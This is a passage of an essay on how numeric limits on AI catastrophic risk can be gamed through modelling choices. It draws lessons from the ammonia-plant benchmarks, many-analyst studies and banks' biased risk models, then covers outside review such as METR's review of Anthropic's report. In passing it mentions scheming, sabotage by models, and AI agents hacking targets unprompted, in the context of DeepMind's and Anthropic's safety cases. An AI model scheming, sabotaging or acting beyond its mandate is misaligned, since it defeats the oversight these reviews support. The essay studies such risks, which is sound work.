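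The uncertainty about the facts is still large, since the highest of the 12 results is 160 times the lowest. This uncertainty accounts for more than half of the 5,120-fold range in the full multiverse, measured on a logarithmic scale. A regulator could eliminate the rest by wording the limit precisely.

### Who picks the options

The analyst who decides which options to include can shape the result. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that analysed the same three data sets on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One team ran a specification curve analysis and concluded that any link was small. The other disputed some of the first team's decisions, ran its own analysis, and found a substantial link between social media use and lower well-being in girls.

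A developer could raise the share of specifications under the limit using only defensible options. It might leave out the specifications with no safeguard credit, on the reasonable ground that its model has safeguards, and the share would then be 26 of 64. A critic who thought nobody could demonstrate a 95% credit would leave those specifications out instead, and would find only 8 of 64 under the limit.

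Fixing the list of options before seeing any results is one protection against choosing them to suit a conclusion. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) did this for 324 papers, using AI agents to rebuild each analysis and run the alternatives. An agent had to settle the full grid of options before any agent estimated an alternative, and no agent could read a published critique of the paper it was analysing. Using AI doesn't by itself remove the problem. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that the spread of conclusions from AI analysts is "steerable", and it recommends publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data.

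Fixing the list of options in advance protects a risk estimate less well than it protects a statistical study. A researcher often can't tell beforehand whether excluding an outlier will strengthen or weaken a finding. But giving safeguards more credit obviously lowers a risk estimate, so a developer can list options that favour low results before it computes anything. It is safer to have someone else choose the options, or to have both sides submit a list.

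Steegen et al. accept that listing the options is subjective, but argue that presenting a single combination is much more misleading. Del Giudice and Gangestad address the related worry that sorting the options lets researchers pick the ones they like. They answer that researchers have to justify each decision with evidence or theory, and that publishing these reasons is part of being transparent. This constrains researchers only if somebody checks the reasons. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, observe that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis, and the same is probably true of most choices in an AI risk estimate.

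Simonsohn and colleagues expect the method to help people argue about which specifications are valid, but not to end those arguments. It helps by separating disagreements about which specifications are acceptable from cases where two analysts accept the same specifications but report different ones. In the example, the developer and the critic both accept the 32 specifications with a 70% credit, and both can see that 7 of those are under the limit. They still disagree about how much the safeguards prevent, and the developer can run more tests to find out.

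## How far the same number has moved in other fields

The 96 results in the bioterrorism example show how far a risk estimate could move, but not how much competent people disagree about the same risk, or how estimates change when a low one saves the estimator's employer money. Safety engineers and social scientists have measured how much honest teams disagree, and economists have studied banks that profit from low risk estimates.

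### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, ran a series of exercises in which independent teams assessed the same installation. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* describes one in which ten teams analysed a backup cooling water supply at the Grohnde nuclear reactor in Germany and tried to quantify failures that disable several components at once.

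Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, recall that in an early exercise on system reliability, individual teams' error ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' results. A team's range allows for uncertainty within its own model, but rarely for the chance that another team would have built a different one. A 90% range from a single AI risk model probably has the same weakness.

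Their own report covers a later exercise, ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from safety authorities, research institutes, a university and a consultancy assessed a plant that stored ammonia, a toxic gas. The plant had one refrigerated 15,000-tonne tank, ten pressurised 100-tonne tanks, pipelines, and stations where ships and trucks unloaded. All the teams received the same documents, could visit the site and question its staff, and analysed the same 11 accidents. This was a research project, so no permit depended on the answers.

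Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. For the rupture of one 10-inch pipe, the highest estimate was 4 in 10,000 per year and the lowest was 1 in 50 million. Much of this gap came from simple facts about the plant. The teams assumed that the relevant stretch of pipe was anything from 10 to 900 metres long, and one assumed that it was in use for only 20 hours a year while others assumed all year. The organisers then fixed the pipe lengths, the hours of use and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated:

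| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, own inputs | With shared inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Ship's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's loading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

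Across all 11 accidents, the median ratio fell from about 150 to 44. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as one to two orders of magnitude for every accident except the one involving the truck's loading arm, but three others still have ratios above 100 in their figures. For the truck's tank, the spread grew because one team's new estimate was over 600 times its old one.

The loading arm estimates show that the result can depend on how an analyst divides an event into causes. One team split the accident into four: the arm breaks, the truck moves, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Failure statistics existed only for the first. The team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total, which was 350 times the next highest estimate. Without that team, the ratio would have been 40. The other teams may have left out real causes,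 or this one may have guessed too high. Nobody knows the true frequency, so we can't tell which.

Two teams took their figures for the rupture of the refrigerated tank from the same source, and the figures still differed by a factor of 50.

The differences also did not cancel out when a team added up its accidents. In the first round, one team gave the highest frequency for nine of the 11 accidents. Lauridsen and colleagues list the analyst's general caution among the causes of the spread, so a company that chooses a risk consultant is also choosing how cautious its estimate will be. With shared inputs, the lowest estimate for a typical accident was about a fifth of the median. A company that commissioned all six teams and published only the lowest figure could therefore make its risk look about five times smaller, even if every team had worked honestly.

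### What the teams thought they were estimating

The teams also calculated how far a lethal cloud of ammonia would spread. Lauridsen and colleagues rate the definition of the accident as the most important source of disagreement about these distances. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed that 40% of the roof failed. In unfavourable weather, the distance at which the gas could kill 1% of people ranged from 250 metres to almost 5 kilometres.

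Some of the gaps between the teams' estimates reflected real ignorance. When liquid ammonia spills onto water, part of it dissolves and part evaporates. The teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%, and their estimates of how far away a ruptured ship's tank could kill people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

Such differences would change what a planner allows near the plant. Five teams with comparable results estimated the zone where a permanent resident's yearly risk of being killed by an accident at the plant exceeds 1 in 100,000. Its average radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. For a limit of 1 in a million, the radius ranged only from 820 to 1,676 metres, so the choice of team mattered much more under the 1 in 100,000 limit.

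The teams did agree that the plant was unacceptable. The Dutch criterion allowed only 10 deaths from an accident at a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, and the teams' estimates at that frequency ranged from 20 to 2,000. The hundredfold spread didn't affect the verdict because every estimate was over the limit. The organisers had invented a dense population around the plant to bring out differences.

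The six teams also largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. This supports Murray and colleagues' advice to use SaferAI's cyber models for comparisons rather than exact values. But the agreement depended on all six teams estimating frequencies. The seventh team instead counted the independent failures needed for each accident. It ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents, while the other six ranked it among the least likely.

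### Many analysts, one data set

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for darker-skinned players. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against darker-skinned players and nine found no significant effect.

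The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the spread. The teams also rated one another's methods, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, but these ratings didn't explain the spread either.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to trace such differences to their causes. They gave 73 teams international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, and the teams had to submit their plans before running their models, which removed the usual rewards for a striking result.

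Even so, a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, about 17% were significantly positive, and the rest showed no significant effect. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged it untestable with these data in 12.

Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 choices and characteristics, each shared by at least three teams, and tested how well these predicted the results. Decisions about research design explained 2.6% of the variation, and the researchers' expertise and beliefs at most 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained. Of the variation between teams, as opposed to among one team's own models, 82% was unexplained.

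Each team's code fully determined its results, so the unexplained variation wasn't random. But with only 71 teams reporting numbers, the statistics couldn't separate the effects of so many choices and their combinations. Differences between risk estimates are easier to trace, because most estimates multiply a few factors and a reader can see which factor differs, though not why one analyst entered 0.3 and another 3. A multiverse analysis may also miss much of the real disagreement, since it varies only the choices its maker thought of.

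Critics of both studies blame the question more than the analysts. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the red-card data with a precise question and found a much narrower range of results. They argue that the teams had interpreted the original, unclear question differently. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the immigration study tested several hypotheses rather than one, because the survey covered six policy areas, from jobs to pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce the common situation in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

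The critics' point and the ammonia teams' different ideas of a "catastrophic rupture" are both reasons to word a numeric limit precisely. But precise wording wouldn't resolve the guesses about flanges.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

None of these teams gained anything from a low answer, but banks often do. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Capital is expensive, so banks benefit from a lower requirement. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a large bank could base the requirement on its own estimates of the probability that each borrower would default within a year. Banks built the models that produced these estimates, and supervisors approved them.

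A new model's lower estimate may be biased, or the model may be better. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) could separate the two explanations because German supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years. During that period a bank's estimates affected its capital requirement for some loans but not for others, and it had to report estimates for both.

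Behn and colleagues compared many pairs of banks that had lent to the same firm, where only one bank in each pair had approval to use its own estimates to set capital for the portfolio containing the loan. Both banks were estimating the probability that the firm would default within a year. The estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower, which reduced the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

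Borrowers defaulted more often than the approved models had predicted, so the models' lower estimates were not more accurate. The same banks' estimates for loans still awaiting approval showed no such bias. The banks also charged similar or higher interest rates on the approved loans, which suggests they knew about risk that their reported estimates left out. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

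Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks lowered their existing estimates when a portfolio gained approval. The gap came from new loans. By 2010, the underestimate was about one percentage point larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. They stress that their paper is not about outright fraud. The banks used their discretion in ways that happened to save capital. The problem was worse under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

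Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the default probabilities that 15 banks reported for large US loans they shared, using the median estimate for each loan as a benchmark. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities. The difference between a low-capital and a high-capital bank was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted total behind a typical capital requirement by a third.

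A bank that worries less about risk might hold less capital and give lower estimates without trying to satisfy a regulator. Plosser and Santos therefore compared each bank with itself over time and found that when its capital fell, its estimates still fell relative to other banks'. They also looked at the interest rates that lead banks set, because a bank that sincerely saw less risk should have priced its loans accordingly. Its estimates should then have explained its interest rates as well as other banks' estimates explained theirs. Low-capital banks' estimates explained less, so these banks apparently used information to set prices that they left out of their reported estimates.

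How bias varies across borrowers is only weak evidence that banks underestimate risk to save capital, because that motive has been used to explain two different patterns. Behn and colleagues found the most underestimation for the safest borrowers, and argue that a small cut in estimated risk saves the most capital there. Plosser and Santos found the strongest link between bias and capital for riskier borrowers, and argue that a given saving requires a larger cut there. Both findings may be right, since the two studies measure bias differently.

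### Under-reported trading risk

Banks also estimate how much they could lose by trading, usually as a daily loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should exceed its figure about 0.63 times per quarter on average, however risky its trading is. That makes under-reporting easier to distinguish from risk-taking.

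*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 excess losses per quarter over the whole period, close to the expected rate, but the average rose from 0.09 before the financial crisis to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more excess losses in the next quarter.

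Bad models could produce the same pattern if the banks least prepared for the crisis also lost the most capital. To rule this out, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of a step in the capital rules. Regulators set a bank's capital requirement by multiplying its reported risk by a factor, which Begley and colleagues give as 3.00 for up to four excess losses in the past year, 3.40 for five, and 4.00 for ten or more. A bank with four has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty, including closer scrutiny. There is no obvious reason for model quality to drop sharply between four and five, but banks just above the step had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just below it.

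Banks can lower the risk they report in many permitted ways. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, how long the bank assumed it would hold its investments, and how much historical data it used. Banks with little capital chose less conservative methods. In separate work, Sizova found that after US regulators changed the rules to better capture trading risk, banks reported less risk and under-reported it more often.

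### What carries over to AI

The ammonia exercise suggests how widely honest estimates can differ when data are sparse, and the banks show that estimates drift downward when low ones save money. An AI developer under a numeric limit would have both sparse data and a motive to estimate low. The size of the drift is harder to predict. Banks lowered their default estimates by roughly a quarter. A cut of that size would bring a yearly risk of 1.05% under a limit of 1% but not under a limit of 0.5%. The banks' default records probably kept them from going further. No comparable record exists for AI-enabled epidemics, so an AI estimate could drift further before it looked unreasonable.

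Banks also discover their errors sooner. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that in 2025 the Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions of dollars more in capital, after a quarter in which US banks' excess losses were the most frequent since 2021. Suppose a bank understates its risk, so that its losses exceed its figure on 3% of days instead of 1%. It would average 7.5 excess losses over a year of 250 trading days. If the days are independent, it has about an 87% chance of reaching the five that trigger a higher factor, compared with about 11% for an accurate bank.

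Suppose an AI developer reports a yearly epidemic risk of 0.35% when the true risk is 1.05%. This is also a threefold understatement, but at the true rate, the expected number of epidemics would take about 700 years to reach 7.5.

The German results also suggest checking new estimates for drift, because the banks did not revise their old ones downwards. AI developers release new models every few months, and each one needs a new estimate with its own choices of scope, baseline and safeguard credit. A developer's estimates could become steadily more favourable from one model to the next without any of them being revised.

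There are reasons to expect AI developers to behave better than the banks did. A developer that published a low estimate shortly before a disaster would face lawsuits and lasting damage to its reputation. Banks sent their estimates for individual loans to supervisors in confidence, whereas anyone who can follow the arithmetic can criticise a published risk model. Outsiders such as METR and Mowshowitz already examine Anthropic's reports in detail, and the company raised two of its four risk grades in August 2026, though no numeric limit required it to.

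These pressures are real, but banks were under pressure too. Supervisors approved their models before use and required the banks to validate them every year. Legal risk can also encourage low estimates, since a high published estimate could later serve as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Developers' candour under today's rules is also weak evidence of how they would behave under a binding limit. In the same years, the same German banks gave less biased estimates for loans where the estimates didn't affect their capital.

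Also, outsiders can criticise only what a developer publishes. If Anthropic had published its totals for novel weapons without the probabilities behind them, nobody outside the company could have worked out that it had probably counted ten actors, or asked why.

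## Checking an estimate from outside

Suppose a developer publishes an estimate of 900 added deaths a year, below a limit of 1,000. The developer started from Righetti's figure of 12,000, subtracted 70% for safeguards, and counted a quarter of the remainder because three other developers offer equally capable models. Nothing in the document is false, but a reviewer can still test the estimate in several ways.

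### From the list of choices to the failing number

The reviewer starts by reconstructing the choices behind the estimate: pathways, baseline, experts, safeguard credit, accounting and summary statistic. Some of these may not be stated. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

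Other choices are visible but easy to overlook. Anthropic's February 2026 table of results for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a trial in which people with AI help scored 2.53 times as high as a control group at planning to acquire a biological weapon, below a threshold of 2.8. According to a note in the table, the trial tested an older model, Claude Opus 4.

Next, the reviewer compares the estimate with the developer's earlier ones. Suppose the previous report also gave 900, for an older model, but counted the whole risk, while the new report counts only a quarter of it. The risk appears unchanged, but under the old accounting the new model's figure would be 3,600. The reviewer can also apply the old wording of a threshold to the new model when a developer has reworded it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz expects that if any leading developer's model crosses a threshold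 in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other way around it. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but thinks changes made in response to a pending event should need much stronger justification.

The reviewer then changes the most influential choices, one at a time or in a full multiverse analysis:

| Change to the estimate of 900 | Result |
|---|---|
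| No safeguard credit | 3,000 |
| Whole risk instead of a quarter | 3,600 |
| Mean instead of median | 3,600 |
| AI also helps find viruses | 3,600 |
| Previous generation of AI as the baseline | 450 |
| Figures from Righetti's reviewers | 450 |

Any of the first four changes puts the estimate over the limit. The reviewer can also work backwards from the limit to find the safeguard credit the developer needs to pass. It needs at least 67% if its share of the risk is a quarter, and about 92% if it is assigned the whole risk. The developer's evidence might support the lower figure but not the higher one.

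Making a separate estimate is a more demanding way to test a developer's estimate. The reviewer should do this before studying the developer's, to avoid anchoring on it. The DeepMind reviewers worked out their own routes to severe harm and compared them with the company's. DeepMind had assumed that a misaligned AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. The reviewers cited two accidents that involved no stealth: a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Their review took about four person-months.

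METR also made its own assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risks from misaligned AI agents inside those companies.

Two estimates will rarely match. The ammonia teams disagreed widely even with shared inputs, so a reviewer who gets 2,000 hasn't refuted an estimate of 900. The comparison is useful mainly because both sides can trace the difference to particular factors and argue about those.

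Finally, the reviewer asks what evidence would have made the estimate fail. In the example, tests showing that safeguards stop only half of the uplift would have raised the estimate to 1,500. But if the developer would then have switched to the newer baseline, the estimate would have been 750 and the tests would not have changed the decision. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that a safety case state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. This matters especially for AI because the argument relies on models lacking certain abilities, and developers are deliberately improving some of them.

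### METR's review of the February report

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* applied several of these tests to a qualitative assessment. Anthropic had argued that there was a "very low" risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research.

Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document containing its staff survey questions, details of its follow-up with respondents and some results from monitoring the pace of its research. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR began the review on 6 March 2026, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and delivered the review on 27 April. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication, but did neither. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none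 appeared. In future, METR wants Anthropic to be able to make redactions but not veto publication.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff because Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the automated tests for the results to rule much out. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model matching an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 and Anthropic still rated the risk "very low", so a reader could reasonably ask what score would have changed the rating.

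The survey had a similar weakness. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The 16 people would have ticked the same box whether they all put the chance at 40% or all put it at 0.1%.

Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also thought that the survey's wording might encourage low answers, since one table had questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

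METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had treated the automation of AI research as an early sign of automation in other dangerous fields, but hadn't explained why AI research would come first. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of AI with human experts in each field.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating on this evidence alone. It still agreed with the rating because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated an important field of research since its release.

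METR expected Anthropic to respond by disclosing that one person hadn't directly answered and by describing the software improvements in the question as "modest". These changes would make the account of the survey more accurate without adding evidence about the risk. In its updated review, METR assumes both changes and still calls the evidence inadequate.

### What a review can miss

METR's review shows that outsiders can find miscounted answers, leading questions and missing steps in an argument within a few weeks. But their conclusions may depend on evidence that doesn't exist when a developer decides whether to release a model. In a separate review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

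Reviewers are also unlikely to find a problem that the developer doesn't know about. The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters that The Next Web reported was still open when METR began its work in March. METR was not reviewing the chapters on biological weapons, but a reviewer of those chapters would have found no hint of the gap in them.

Developers may also withhold the records that outsiders would need to test a claim. Anthropic has claimed that its normal safeguards would have prevented three cybersecurity incidents. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that nobody outside the company can evaluate this claim while Anthropic withholds the logs.

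A reviewer also cannot tell from a final report how many other estimates the developer computed first. A developer could keep a dated record of every version and give the reviewer access to it. The record would show, for example, whether the developer introduced the quarter share only after computing an estimate of 3,600.

### Proposals from a workshop of 22 experts

In September 2026 Jackson, Raman and colleagues, from SaferAI and other organisations, published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, an agenda for dealing with such problems, based on a workshop with 22 experts. The paper starts with the difficulty of validation. Analysts normally validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened. They can check a flood model against flood records, but the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened. The workshop participants didn't settle what standard of validation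 would be good enough, but they suggested some partial ones.

One way to check an estimate is to test the model's internal stability. An analyst can see whether a plausible change in one input greatly alters the result, and whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the figures. A model that passes may still be wrong, but the test shows where errors would affect the result most.

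Another way to check an estimate is to validate one part of the model at a time. An analyst could record the result the model predicts for an uplift trial, run the trial, and compare the two before updating the model. In Righetti's model, this would work for the share of graduates who can make a virus, but not for the share who would try.

The participants also wanted developers to record the assumption behind each parameter, the evidence for it, and their confidence in it. Developers would then revise their estimates when new evidence appeared, not only on a schedule. If a developer had recorded "filters run on all traffic" as an assumption behind its safeguard credit, it would know which figure to revise when it found unfiltered traffic.

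The participants argued that an organisation shouldn't sell services to a developer and later audit it. Some thought developers should build the basic risk models and outsiders should use their own information to challenge or extend them. Touzet and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which regulators then compare the audited results with limits set in advance. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators as a topic for research. Random assignment would prevent a developer from choosing a lenient reviewer, though few organisations can currently do these evaluations.

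They propose tiered disclosure, in which the public would see the broad findings, while trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and parameters that might help an attacker. Participants thought that a model's structure was often more useful to share than its parameter values, but checking a numeric limit requires the values too. A reader who knew only that the developer had applied a safeguard credit and divided the remaining risk couldn't tell whether it had multiplied by 0.075 or 0.75. Righetti published the parameters of a bioterrorism model without describing methods of attack, so developers could probably publish more than this proposal suggests.

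The participants also favoured legal protection, or a "safe harbour", for those who disclose a risk in good faith before they have fixed it. This would reduce the legal risk of publishing a high estimate, but it would have to exclude developers that disclose a danger and then do nothing about it.

### Rules that take choices away from the developer

A regulator can also reduce the need for review by making some of the choices itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) convened experts who called for more standardised risk tiers, so that people could compare and combine developers' assessments. The next table applies five possible rules, one at a time, to the 96 specifications of the bioterrorism estimate, of which 27 are under the limit of 1,000 added deaths:

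| Rule | Choice it removes | Specifications still under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scenarios, including AI help in finding viruses | Pathways | 7 of 48 |
| A no-AI baseline and no division between developers | Baseline and accounting | 2 of 24 |
| Safeguard credit capped at 70% | Credit above the cap | 8 of 64 |
| A panel chosen by the regulator | Whose figures to use | 10 or 17 of 48, depending on the panel |
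| A floor at 72.5% of a standard estimate of 3,600 | Any result below 2,610 | None |

Standard scenarios stop a developer from leaving out an inconvenient pathway, but they can become outdated. SaferAI's list of attackers became outdated within months, when AI agents hacked real targets unprompted. A regulator could let developers add scenarios to the standard set but not remove any.

Prescribing the baseline and the accounting unit has less of a downside, because these choices mostly determine what the estimate measures. The main drawback is that one convention can't suit every decision.

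A cap on safeguard credit protects against undiscovered gaps, but it treats good and excellent safeguards alike. Under a 90% cap, a developer that stops 90% of the uplift and one that stops 99% would both report 1,200 added deaths, although the second leaves only 120. The second developer would have spent money on extra protection that did not lower its estimate. A regulator could raise the cap for developers that pass more independent tests.

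If the regulator chooses the panel, a developer can't pick experts for their optimism. But a single misunderstood question would affect every developer's estimate, and regular panels may be hard to fill, as SaferAI's was.

The floor comes from banking. Under the Basel III reforms of 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, may not fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard methods give. With the same floor and a limit of 1,000 deaths, a developer could pass only if the standard estimate were below about 1,380, however low its own estimate was. This limits how far a developer's estimate can fall below the standard one, but it still allows a bias of up to 27.5%, similar to the bias in German banks' default estimates. It also gives a developer little reason to build a more accurate model if the risk is far below the standard estimate. An AI regulator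 would also have to build its standard method from expert judgement, because it lacks the long records of losses that banking regulators could use.

All five rules can make every estimate wrong in the same direction. Shared inputs brought the ammonia teams' estimates for one pipe much closer together, but the teams would have agreed just as closely if the organisers had given them all the same wrong length for the pipe. A regulator could guard against this by requiring each developer to publish its own best estimate next to the standard one.

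Committing to a method before computing any results prevents modellers from adjusting it later, but Jackson and colleagues expect thresholds registered in advance to require simpler, more repeatable models.

Sceptics can object that such rules only move the discretion to whoever writes them. In the table, the regulator's choice between two respectable panels changes the number of passing specifications from 10 to 17, and developers would lobby for the panel that gives 17. Workshop participants discussed a similar problem with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the results of many independent models. Jackson and colleagues note that its reliance on consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates.

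The reply is that a regulator has to defend one baseline to all developers and to the public, and can't quietly change it for a single release. A developer that picks its own baseline knows which option would let it release its next model.

This reply is most convincing for choices that no evidence could settle, such as whether a limit applies to the mean or the median. Someone has to make those choices, and it should not be the company subject to the limit. The amount of misuse that safeguards prevent, however, is a question of fact, so a fixed cap makes sense only where good tests are lacking.
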